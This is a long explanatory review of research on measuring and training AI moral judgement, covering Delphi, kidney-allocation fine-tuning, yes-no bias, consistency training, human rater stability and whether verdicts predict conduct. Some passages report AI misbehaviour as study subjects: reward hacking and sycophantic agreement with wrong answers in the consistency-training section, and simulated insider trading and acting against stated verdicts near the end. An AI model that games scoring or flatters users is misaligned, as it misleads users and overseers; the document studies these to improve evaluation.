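The public demonstration received more than four million queries and exposed other problems. Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children "okay" but spending $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus found that Delphi rated "becoming a robot" as bad but "becoming a cyborg" as acceptable. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal judgements from it, and a disclaimer appeared on the site within days. Many visitors were looking for mistakes, so these examples don't show how often Delphi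 made them. But the held-out test couldn't have revealed these mistakes, because its cases came from the same collection as the training data.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was descriptive, meaning that it predicted people's judgements and its predictions were not endorsements. They acknowledged that these people were mostly educated, white Americans, and that Delphi had picked up some of their biases. To measure these biases, they combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output denied the right for 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, most often for poor and homeless people. With "should have" in place of "have", the figure was 0.2%.

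They then collected queries that Delphi had got wrong in the public demonstration, paid people to judge them, and trained an improved version called Delphi+. On the same statements, its error rates were 0.7% and 0.1%. Many of the new training examples concerned social groups, so this comparison doesn't show whether other mistakes became rarer. The researchers also built a version that combined Delphi's judgements with explicit moral principles, such as a rule against killing, to handle queries like "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

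Critics rejected the claim that Delphi only described people's moral judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that a model that issues moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The wording of Delphi's answers supports the critics, because "It's rude" reads as a judgement of the act, whereas "most of the Americans we asked would call this rude" would be a description. Delphi's accuracy of 92.8% supports only the descriptive statement.

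### Choosing between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?*, by Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, includes a comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. The researchers first gave eight well-known models 14 choices that earlier researchers had put to people. Each choice was between two patients who needed the same kidney and could differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

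People went against the majority in 17.31% of their answers. The models did so less often, from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These percentages must refer to each group's own majority, because Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, favoured patients with fewer dependants. They therefore measure how varied the answers were, not how well the models agreed with people.

The models usually favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as people did, but weighed these factors differently. In a second set of choices, which 289 people had also made, people gave age more weight than drinking. Many models did the opposite, and both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other facts were. The models rarely chose the option to flip a coin. Replacing it with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

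The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 choices. The data came from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients, with the first 30 choices from each person used for training and the last ten for testing. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here W is one of the model's large tables of weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same size as W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B and A have a width of 16, they contain about 131,000 together, less than 1% as many, so training takes fewer computing resources.

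The table gives the percentage of people's test choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | | 76.6 | | 66.6 |
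| Decision tree | | 77.6 | | 64.4 |

With 1,320 test choices, gains of 13 to 21 percentage points are too large to be chance, but the last two rows suggest a modest interpretation. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether one patient is more than 20 years older. Without training on any text about ethics, it predicted people's choices at least as well as the best language model when there were two options. A model can therefore score well on this test by learning only the statistical pattern that links three numbers to a choice.

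The test choices also came from the same people as the training choices and described patients in the same way. The results show that the models learned how this group makes this kind of choice, but not that the models would agree better with other people, or with the same people about a different medical decision.

Fine-tuning also changed which facts influenced the models, bringing their choices closer to people's in two ways. Before fine-tuning, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, but afterwards they did so about as often. They also chose patients with fewer dependants less often than before.

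Fine-tuning improved the models' overall rate of indecision, but not their match with people on individual cases. None of the starting models chose the coin flip, while all four fine-tuned models did so in a substantial share of cases. But more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they didn't flip the coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. A model can match the overall rate of indecision without identifying which cases are difficult. For example, if people flipped the coin on 20% of cases, a model that flipped it on a random 20% would match their overall rate, but only a fifth of its coin flips would fall on the same cases as theirs.

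This test is rather strict, because people disagree about which cases are difficult and the model has no information about which person it is predicting. A fairer test would compare how often the model and people flip a coin for each pair of patients. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the full spread of human answers instead of individual choices. They also warn that their scenarios leave out most of what matters in real kidney allocation and that their participants were mostly from Western, educated populations.

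### Chat fine-tuning and the habit of answering "no"

The kidney study fine-tuned models on the behaviour that the training was meant to change. Fine-tuning for another purpose can also affect moral verdicts. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for biases that such fine-tuning might cause.

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people on dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. On dilemmas that set the overall benefit of an act against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning they favoured doing nothing over acting more often than people did.

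A second study, with 490 people, confirmed this and found another bias. Cheung and colleagues report that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question about the same physical act could change the advice. People didn't show this bias. According to PsyPost, the models still had both biases on more realistic dilemmas.

An invented example shows how testers can separate the two. They ask a model "Should Lena report her flatmate?" and "Should Lena refrain from reporting her flatmate?" Let a be the share of runs that answer "yes" to the first question and b the share that answer "yes" to the second. The model favours reporting in a share a of runs under one wording and 1 − b under the other. The yes–no bias is the difference, and averaging cancels it out:

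$$\text{bias towards "no"} = (1 - b) - a, \qquad \text{support for acting} = \frac{a + (1 - b)}{2}$$

If a is 30% and b is 40%, the model favours reporting in 30% of runs under the first wording and 60% under the second. The gap of 30 points is the bias towards "no", and the average, 45%, is the support for acting. Testers can then compare this 45% with people's answers to look for omission bias. If they had used only the first wording, they would have mistaken much of the bias towards "no" for reluctance to act.

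404 Media quotes the paper as saying that companies may introduce and amplify the bias when they fine-tune models to behave as a good chatbot should, and that the intuitions of developers and lay people "can be a bad guide to moral AI". This is plausible because people don't have the yes–no bias, so a model is unlikely to have learned it by imitating human judgements. A cautious "no" may also look safer to someone rating a chatbot's replies. But GPT-4o is also a chat model and doesn't have the bias, so chat fine-tuning doesn't always produce it.

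To attribute such a bias to chat fine-tuning, testers need to try both wordings on a chat model and on the version it was fine-tuned from. The earlier version may continue the question instead of answering it, so it is best to compare the probabilities that each version gives to "yes" and "no". The company should run this test too, because its starting model is a chat model and may already have the bias.

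### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet wanted to know whether a model that learns to argue better also learns to judge better. They started with a chat version of Gemma 4 that has about 4 billion active weights. They collected 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logic. To rule out easy compromises, they then used software to select the 156 in which either duty could be fulfilled but not both.

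The model wrote arguments about each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as Kant's or a utilitarian's, then compared them in pairs on logic, persuasiveness and how well they helped to resolve the issue. As in EigenBench, a preference that depended on the order of the arguments counted as a tie. Arguments received a higher reward for winning more comparisons and a penalty for being longer than the others. The training directly adjusted only the visible answers, not the private reasoning before them.

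De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used three outside collections to test the model before and after fine-tuning. They took ambiguous dilemmas from MoralChoice and reversed the order of the two actions. ELEPHANT has 1,391 requests for advice, each also retold from the other person's side. A model that supports the narrator in both versions sides with whoever is speaking. ELEPHANT also measures whether a model accepts the user's framing, for example by explaining how to report a flatmate discreetly without questioning whether to report him at all. In MORABLES, the model must choose the right moral of a fable from five options.

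They also tried the starting model with four examples in its prompt, either chosen to demonstrate the desired behaviour or picked at random. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Before | After | Chosen examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 | 48.8 |
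| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 | 81.4 |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | | |

Training more than halved the order flips and made the advice much more direct. But the model sided with the narrator almost as often as before and accepted the user's framing more often. Its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 4.8.

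Order may influence the model as much as before, despite the fall in order flips. A more decisive model also has lower repeat disagreement, which alone would reduce the flips at the temperature of 0.7 used in these tests.

The framing result depends heavily on the judge. The 5.2% and 7.5% come from each model's scores for its own answers, so the judge changed along with the model. When a larger version of Gemma 4 was used as a fixed judge, the figures were 54.3% and 58.6%, an increase of 4.3 points with an interval from 1.5 to 7.0. Acceptance rose under both methods, but the rates were far higher with the fixed judge. People haven't checked either set of scores.

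Prompting alone did better than training on several measures. With the chosen examples in its prompt, the starting model had fewer order flips than the trained model and sided with the narrator much less often. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those examples demonstrated the behaviour that scores well on the test and the training didn't. But the examples also raised the model's acceptance of the user's framing to 29%, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from five. Random examples reduced order flips too, so making the verdicts more stable didn't require carefully chosen ones.

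After fine-tuning, the model used "must" and "should" far more often and "because" and "although" less often, and the reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style. This happened under all five ethical viewpoints. It suggests that the model learned to sound like someone giving a ruling, which would explain its direct advice, but firm advice can still rest on the user's assumptions.

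The gain in stability did not extend to comparing arguments written by people. On that task, the model's preference depended on the order of the arguments in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before. In the pairs where the model made a stable choice both before and after training, it picked the argument that people preferred about equally often.

Two variants of the training, one that used invented dilemmas instead of the novels and one that also trained the private reasoning, reduced order flips about as much as the main version. Both sided with the narrator 4 to 5 points more often than the main version did. All three versions became stable without becoming better judges. This shared result is more persuasive than the differences between versions, some of which may be due to luck because the researchers trained each version only once.

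### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also use consistency training, which directly rewards a model for giving similar answers to related prompts or on repeated runs, usually without telling it which answer is right. This saves the cost of human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether the method is safe.

A simple calculation shows the danger. Suppose a model sides with the user with probability p, and training rewards it whenever two of its answers match. The chance of a match is

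$$A(p) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If p is 0.7, the answers match 58% of the time. They match 68% of the time if p rises to 0.8 and 50% if it falls to 0.5, so the reward trains the model to side with the user even more often. If p started at 0.3, the same reward would train the model to side with the user less often. Rewarding matching answers strengthens the model's existing tendency, whether or not that tendency is right.

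Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, measured the fault, applied one of seven kinds of consistency training, and measured the fault again. Some methods had the model produce several answers and trained it on the one in which it was most confident. Others trained it to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contained a misleading cue. The table summarises about 170 runs for each fault.

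| Fault | Runs in which it became rarer |
|---|---|
| Misbehaving widely after training on narrow bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on accidental patterns in the data | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% |

A training method with no systematic effect would score about 50%, so consistency training tended to reduce the first two faults and increase agreement with the user. Africa and Mani suggest that loophole exploitation takes many forms that break down when a model is pushed to be consistent, whereas agreeing with the user is a single stable behaviour. One method, which makes a model's internal activity similar with and without the cue, reduced loophole exploitation by 55 percentage points but increased agreement with users' wrong answers by 19 points.

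In a control experiment, they trained each model on its own most likely answers, with no comparison or selection. This reduced loophole exploitation by 7 points, so part of the benefit seems to come from training on self-written answers rather than from consistency. The control hardly changed agreement with the user, which rose by 4 to 8 points under two methods that select or revise answers. Selecting answers with a separate reward model also increased agreement, although that isn't consistency training. How developers choose the answers may therefore matter more than requiring consistency.

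The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. Consistency training made Llama models without chat fine-tuning agree with wrong answers 19.8 points more often, but had almost no average effect on the chat versions. Earlier researchers had found that two of the seven methods made models agree with wrong answers less often. Africa and Mani explain that those researchers started with ordinary models, which usually gave sound answers when the prompt contained no cue, so training them to repeat those answers did no harm.

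These experiments are only indirect evidence about ethics. The faults were artificial, and the test of agreement with users involved arithmetic, such as whether the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. It is easier to tell that a user is wrong about arithmetic than about a flatmate, so the effect on moral advice could be larger or smaller.

### When a metric becomes the target

Some properties improved together in these studies. On the kidney choices, the models agreed more with people after fine-tuning and also made more use of the facts that people cared about. Both changes depend on the same pattern in the training data, so they were likely to occur together.

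Consistency could more easily improve without a matching gain in alignment. The tournament made verdicts more stable under reordering, but the model got fewer fables right. Consistency training could also make a model agree more reliably with a mistaken user. In the kidney study, alignment itself improved only in part, because the models came closer to people's overall rate of indecision but were not undecided about the same cases as people.

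None of these experiments measured faithfulness before and after fine-tuning, but the tournament gives one reason to do so. After training, the words in the model's answers overlapped 35% less with the words in its private reasoning. The answers might still give the model's reasons accurately in different words, or the training could have separated the explanation from the thinking behind the verdict. A cue test on both versions of the model would help to distinguish these possibilities.

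Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In an ordinary model, frequent order flips may mean the model hasn't understood the dilemma, so a low flip rate is mildly reassuring. But training can lower the rate without improving the understanding, which makes a low rate much weaker evidence. The tournament shows that this can happen even when the metric isn't the target, since it rewarded good arguments and the stable verdicts were a side effect.

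The company could still reward its model for giving the same verdict on reworded dilemmas, but the model's flip rate on similar rewordings would then mainly show whether the training had worked. To learn whether the model's judgement had improved, the company would need tests not used in the reward, such as dilemmas with changed moral facts, stories retold from the other person's side, and new customer dilemmas judged by people. It should choose these tests before training begins and run them on both versions of the model. If it keeps adjusting the training until those scores improve, the tests also become training targets, and the company will need new ones.

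## Human studies: how far human moral judgement can validate the metrics

The company plans to have people judge new customer dilemmas once it has trained its model. That check is only useful if people's judgements are a sound standard, which the company has so far assumed. People can help validate a metric in three ways. Raters can answer the same dilemmas as the models, to show whether models with high scores agree with them more often. Readers or experts can compare answers without knowing who wrote them and choose the better ones. Testers can record what models do when they are able to act, and check whether the scores predicted it.

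### How often people change their answers

A panel member who calls Lena's act unacceptable on Monday may call it acceptable on Thursday. Most surveys include each question only once, so they can't reveal this. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions repeatedly over two weeks. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, six of the choices appeared twice in each of up to ten sessions, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. Three of these choices were easy, and people disagreed on the other three.

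The researchers measured stability as the share of times a person picked their more frequent choice. Among the 52 people they analysed, it averaged over 99% on the easy choices and 86% to 88% on the divisive ones. People therefore departed from their usual answer on a divisive choice about 12% to 14% of the time, though the abstract gives a wider range of 10% to 18% for both experiments. Only five of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six choices.

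These figures aren't comparable with a model's repeat disagreement, because someone who is 80% stable gives different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), not 20%. The middle column below estimates repeat disagreement from the published averages and standard deviations. The last column shows how often two people would disagree, given how the answers split.

| Split on the divisive choice | One person's two answers differ | Two people's answers differ |
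|---|---|---|
| 63% to 37% | 20% | 47% |
| 53% to 47% | 19% | 50% |
| 72% to 28% | 17% | 40% |

Two people disagree with each other more than twice as often as one person contradicts their own earlier choice. Most of the disagreement on these choices therefore comes from differences in people's views, but a substantial part would remain even if everyone held the same view and changed their answers this often.

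Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the divisive choices, they took a median of eight seconds when they departed from their usual answer and six when they kept to it. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much priority each person gave to each patient, and found that answers were less stable when the two patients had similar priority. Instability in the population may be higher than in the study, because 30 of the 82 people recruited answered too few questions to be included, and those who remained may have been more conscientious.

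An unstable panel also affects any model trained on its answers. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session, then had the models predict choices between every possible pair of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of these predictions. Some disagreement was inevitable because each model had learned from only one session. When the researchers repeated the exercise with simulated people who followed a fixed rule, the models agreed on 89%. The nine-point difference may reflect people changing their approach between sessions, although real people's choices may also be harder to learn than a fixed rule. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) points out that computational approaches to such decisions assume people have stable, well-defined moral preferences.

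Other kinds of moral question produce similar results. In earlier research that Boerstler and colleagues cite, people judged whether someone should sacrifice one person to save several others, as in the trolley problem. When they judged the same dilemmas again about a week later, 8% to 20% changed their answer, depending on the dilemma. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared such dilemmas with two questionnaires about moral values and found that answers to all three were about equally stable.

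If a panel member changes their answer because they have thought more about Lena's case and found a better argument, the company should prefer the later answer. But Rehren found that such reasoning could not easily explain why people's answers changed. In the trolley research, people who changed an answer in the second week were more likely to change it again in the third, which we wouldn't expect if a good argument had persuaded them.

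This instability makes some disagreements between models and people hard to interpret. In their kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues also tested models on choices from Boerstler and colleagues' research. The models nearly always matched people on the easy choices, but on several divisive ones, most models favoured the patient whom most people rejected. For example, they gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and less to the time a patient had waited. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that this reflects stable differences in how models resolve moral conflicts. That may be true, but people's judgements are less stable. A majority of 53% to 47% could easily reverse with another 52 people, so a model that disagrees with it is not clearly wrong.

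### When people would rather not choose

People may also be undecided when asked only once, and a survey that forces them to choose will hide this. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which patient should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while the other 62 people could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%.

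Ignoring these answers, or counting each as half a vote for each patient, does not reproduce what people do when they have to choose.

| | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Group that had to choose | 83% |
| Group with a coin, ignoring coin flips | 89% |
| Group with a coin, splitting each flip equally | 77% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, the 275 coin flips would have had to split about 71% to 29% in favour of the more popular patient to produce the first figure. Undecided people therefore seem to have a weak preference that counts as a full vote when they are forced to choose. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, one patient has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin did.

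People also had different reasons for flipping. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several possible rules to the answers of 106 people who had flipped the coin at least once in a second survey. For 29 people, the best fit was a rule of flipping when the patients seemed about equally deserving, and for 22 it was flipping when both seemed highly deserving. A neural network fitted best for another 30, but it doesn't show why they flipped. An undecided answer can therefore mean that someone thinks the choice is unimportant, or that they find it too important to make comfortably.

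The company's panel could answer only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Of the 36 people who judged Lena's act unacceptable, some may have been certain and others may have barely leaned that way. Adding a third option, "I can't decide", would help to separate them, and the company could also ask people why they chose their answer. The company would then have to give its model the same options, because the model would look too decisive if only it were forced to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

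### The reliability ceiling

If people's ratings are partly noise, no model can agree with them perfectly. The highest agreement that any model could reach is called the reliability ceiling, and a simple formula gives this ceiling for correlations.

Suppose people and a model rate how wrong a set of acts is. Each rating consists of a stable part, t, and an error, e, that has nothing to do with the other values. For the human ratings, h = t_h + e_h, and for the model's ratings, m = t_m + e_m. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the stable part. The errors don't help the two sets of ratings to rise and fall together, but they do increase the spread of each set, which lowers the correlation:

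$$\text{corr}(h, m) = \text{corr}(t_h, t_m)\sqrt{R_h R_m} \;\le\; \sqrt{R_h R_m}$$

The inequality holds because the correlation between the stable parts can't exceed 1.

Suppose the reliability of a single person's ratings is 0.2, which means that 20% of the variation reflects a judgement that all the raters share and 80% is specific to the rater or the occasion. Averaging the ratings of 16 people leaves the shared 0.2 unchanged but divides the other 0.8 by 16, leaving 0.05. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. The general rule is the Spearman–Brown formula, where k is the number of raters:

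$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

A perfectly stable model has a reliability of 1, so its ceiling is the square root of the panel's reliability.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for a perfectly stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

If the model's ratings vary between runs and have a reliability of 0.9, the ceiling on its correlation with 16 raters falls to √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85.

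A correlation of 0.85 can therefore be nearly perfect with one panel and mediocre with another. The ceiling can also rule out disagreement among annotators as the explanation for a low correlation. The annotators who validated SaGE agreed closely enough to put the ceiling at roughly 0.93, but SaGE's correlation with them was only 0.592.

Averaging people's ratings raises the highest correlation a model can reach with them, but it also hides disagreement. Suppose two people's ratings of the same acts have a correlation of 0.2, and one person's ratings a week apart have a correlation of 0.6. Then 0.2 of the variation in a person's ratings is shared with other people, 0.4 comes from stable personal views, and 0.4 changes from week to week. Only the last part is noise, yet averaging over many people shrinks the personal views just as much. A model that captured the shared part perfectly would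 have a correlation of 0.89 with the average of 16 people's ratings, but only 0.45 with a typical person's ratings.

The company can reduce the noise without hiding disagreement between people by asking each person several times and averaging that person's answers. With four ratings of each act instead of one, the reliability of a person's score rises from 0.6 to 0.86. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) recommends sampling people's kidney-allocation choices repeatedly over time, so that the answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting judgements. This costs more per person, and people who remember their earlier answers may simply repeat them.

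The ceiling holds only if the model's errors and the panel's errors are unrelated. If the same emotive phrase makes both the model and the raters harsher, their shared error will make their ratings move together, and the correlation can exceed the ceiling. In a small test, the correlation can also exceed it by chance. A correlation above the ceiling is a reason to look for a shared source of error.

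### Whether readers prefer the model's answers

Asking readers which answer is better seems to avoid the need for an agreed verdict. In a moral Turing test, people read moral judgements by a person and by a machine and try to tell which is which. In a comparative version, they say which judgement is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both with GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). Their sample was chosen to resemble the US adult population. The abstract gives its size as 299, but the final analysis covered 286 people.

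Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers chose the best of 68 students' answers but kept GPT-4's first reply each time. At first they didn't tell participants that a computer had written any of the passages, and only seven participants guessed it.

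A participant's score for each quality could range from −10 (choosing GPT-4 in every pair) to +10 (choosing the student in every pair). The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for agreement with the passage, −1 for trustworthiness and 0 for compassion. Without ties, a score of −2 means choosing GPT-4 six times and the student four times, so the preference was consistent but not overwhelming.

The researchers then revealed that one passage in each pair was computer-generated and asked participants to identify it. On average, they were right 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed this version of the test. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the quality of GPT-4's passages may have helped people recognise them. Many participants also mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's passages were about 25% longer than the students'.

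These results show that readers liked the passages, but not that the judgements in them were sound. In the paper's published example, a man robs a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money, and both passages call this wrong. Readers who preferred one were choosing between explanations of the same verdict. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* suggests that sophisticated language may have shaped how intelligent the models seemed in such tests.

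Readers can also favour a model because it gives popular verdicts. As Lena's case showed, always giving the majority's verdict leads to more agreement with individual people than varying the verdict in proportion to the panel's votes. A model that sides with the majority would therefore agree with people more often than a typical person would, even if every explanation were equally good.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two early models in the GPT-3.5 family, then asked new participants to judge who had written each answer and whether they agreed with it. For distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with people's. But that model was also less willing than people to endorse the sacrifice in these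 dilemmas. The agreement measure combined the verdict with the explanation, so the model may have gained agreement by giving the verdict that participants already favoured.

Garcia and colleagues mainly studied how beliefs about who wrote an answer affect agreement with it. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. Whatever the true source, they agreed less with answers that they believed came from AI. The researchers call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour their own group. However, participants formed these beliefs themselves, so disliking an answer may have led them to believe that AI wrote it. To find out whether belief affects agreement or the reverse, testers would have to label answers "person" or "AI" at random.

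They also used another model to shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors. This made the answers harder to identify, but participants still agreed less with those they attributed to AI. Length and typing errors influenced participants' guesses about who wrote an answer but did not clearly affect whether they agreed with it. Style may therefore matter less to agreement than Aharoni and colleagues' results suggest, although the two studies asked different questions about texts from different models.

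Using experts as raters would not necessarily solve the problem. Garcia and colleagues cite a later study by Dillion and colleagues, which compared a model with an expert ethicist and also found that people rated the model's answers highly. But those raters were not experts, and Kilov and colleagues' assessors had rated philosophers no higher than lay people. Experts would also disagree with one another. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give ethical advice from a medical ethicist's answers to practice cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only approximate the views of the one who had trained it.

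Blind ratings still measure perceived quality, which matters to an advice service because customers may ignore an answer they find cold or confusing, even if its verdict is right. Using the ratings as evidence of a different property, such as sound reasoning, is a failure of construct validity. The company could test how much its readers notice by adding known faults to some answers, such as a reason based on a fact that isn't in the story. If readers rate the faulty answers as highly as the originals, their ratings aren't evidence that the reasoning is sound.

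### Raters who have taken a model's advice

Advice from a model can also change what raters think. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed each participant one of them before a trolley dilemma. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI chatbot and others that it came from a moral advisor.

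The advice shifted people's verdicts both on pushing a stranger off a bridge and on diverting the trolley with a switch, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so this result is better evidence about labels than the beliefs in Garcia and colleagues' study. But the study measured how far advice moves people, not how much they agree with an answer.

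Most participants didn't notice that the advice had influenced them. When asked whether they would have made the same judgement without it, 80% said yes. But the judgements participants said they would have made without the advice still differed according to which advice they had read. Participants thought other people were more easily swayed, and expected only 67% of them to have made the same judgement without advice.

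The size of the effect is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice. They had planned this exclusion, but it removed people who paid little attention to the advice and were probably less affected by it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it measures the difference between opposing pieces of advice rather than how far each moved people from their original view.

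For the company, the danger is that panel members might consult a chatbot before they answer. Suppose its model would agree with unaided panel members a share a of the time. If a share u of the panel instead copies a chatbot that gives the same verdicts as the company's model, agreement becomes

$$a' = u + (1 - u)a$$

With a at 70% and u at 30%, agreement rises to 79% although the model hasn't improved. The panel would also look more reliable. On a dilemma that splits unaided people evenly, two members agree half the time, but this rises to about 55% if 30% of the panel copies the same chatbot. The company might conclude that its panel had become a better standard, although its members had become less independent of the model they were judging.

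The company would do better to ask panel members whether they used a chatbot than whether one influenced them, because Krügel and colleagues' participants were poor judges of that influence. It would also help to collect some answers under supervision. If the model agrees with the unsupervised answers much more often than with the supervised ones, the company should suspect that advice has affected the panel. It can't undo the effect of advice that people read months earlier, but it can keep answers collected before its own model was released and compare them with a similar group's later answers to the same questions.

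### Whether verdicts predict conduct

The most demanding test of a verdict score is whether it predicts what a model does. Dickerson and colleagues mention research that found discrepancies between models' stated moral beliefs and their decisions. But discrepancies alone don't show that verdicts are useless as predictors.

Suppose five models always call insider trading wrong, but trade on inside information in 0% to 40% of simulated runs. Their verdicts can't predict which models will trade more often, because the verdicts are all the same. Now suppose five other models condemn insider trading in 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of runs, and trade in 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% respectively. Each trades 10 percentage points more often than it would if it acted on its verdicts, but the models that condemn insider trading more often still trade less often. Testers should therefore report both the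 size of the gap between verdicts and conduct and how well verdicts predict differences in conduct between models.

The models in a study must also differ in how they behave. If they all refused to trade on inside information, as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 did in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, the study could not show whether verdict scores predict behaviour.

The verdict and the action must also concern the same moral question. If the company's model thinks that Lena should have spoken to her flatmate, but sends the landlord a message when she asks it to, it isn't necessarily inconsistent. It may think that Lena is entitled to make the decision. A better verdict question is whether an assistant should send the message in those circumstances. Suppose the company asks this about 100 situations, then puts the same model into a simulation of each one with access to an email account.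 These results are invented:

| | Sends the message | Holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: an assistant should send it | 45 | 5 |
| Verdict: an assistant should not send it | 30 | 20 |

The verdicts give some information about the model's conduct, because it sends the message in 90% of the situations where it approves and 60% of those where it disapproves. But its conduct matches its verdict in only 65 of the 100 situations, and someone who always predicted that it would send the message would be right in 75. The company would be unwise to rely on the model's disapproval as a safeguard, since the model still sends the message in most of the situations where it disapproves.

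Noise limits this kind of validation too. Simulated tasks take longer to run than questions, so testers may measure conduct only a few times per model. If the verdict scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the conduct scores 0.3, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.49. An observed correlation of 0.4 would then suggest a strong underlying correlation of 0.4/0.49 ≈ 0.82. If both scores were highly reliable, the same 0.4 would suggest a much weaker one. The company should therefore repeat the simulations often enough to estimate their reliability before deciding whether verdicts predict conduct.

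Simulations may also omit what makes real requests difficult, such as a user who is upset or who gives the important facts only after several messages. With users' permission, the company could take real conversations in which its model decided whether to help, describe each situation to the model in a new conversation, and ask for a verdict. People would have to write the descriptions without knowing what the model had decided, because hints about its decision would make the verdicts look more predictive than they are.
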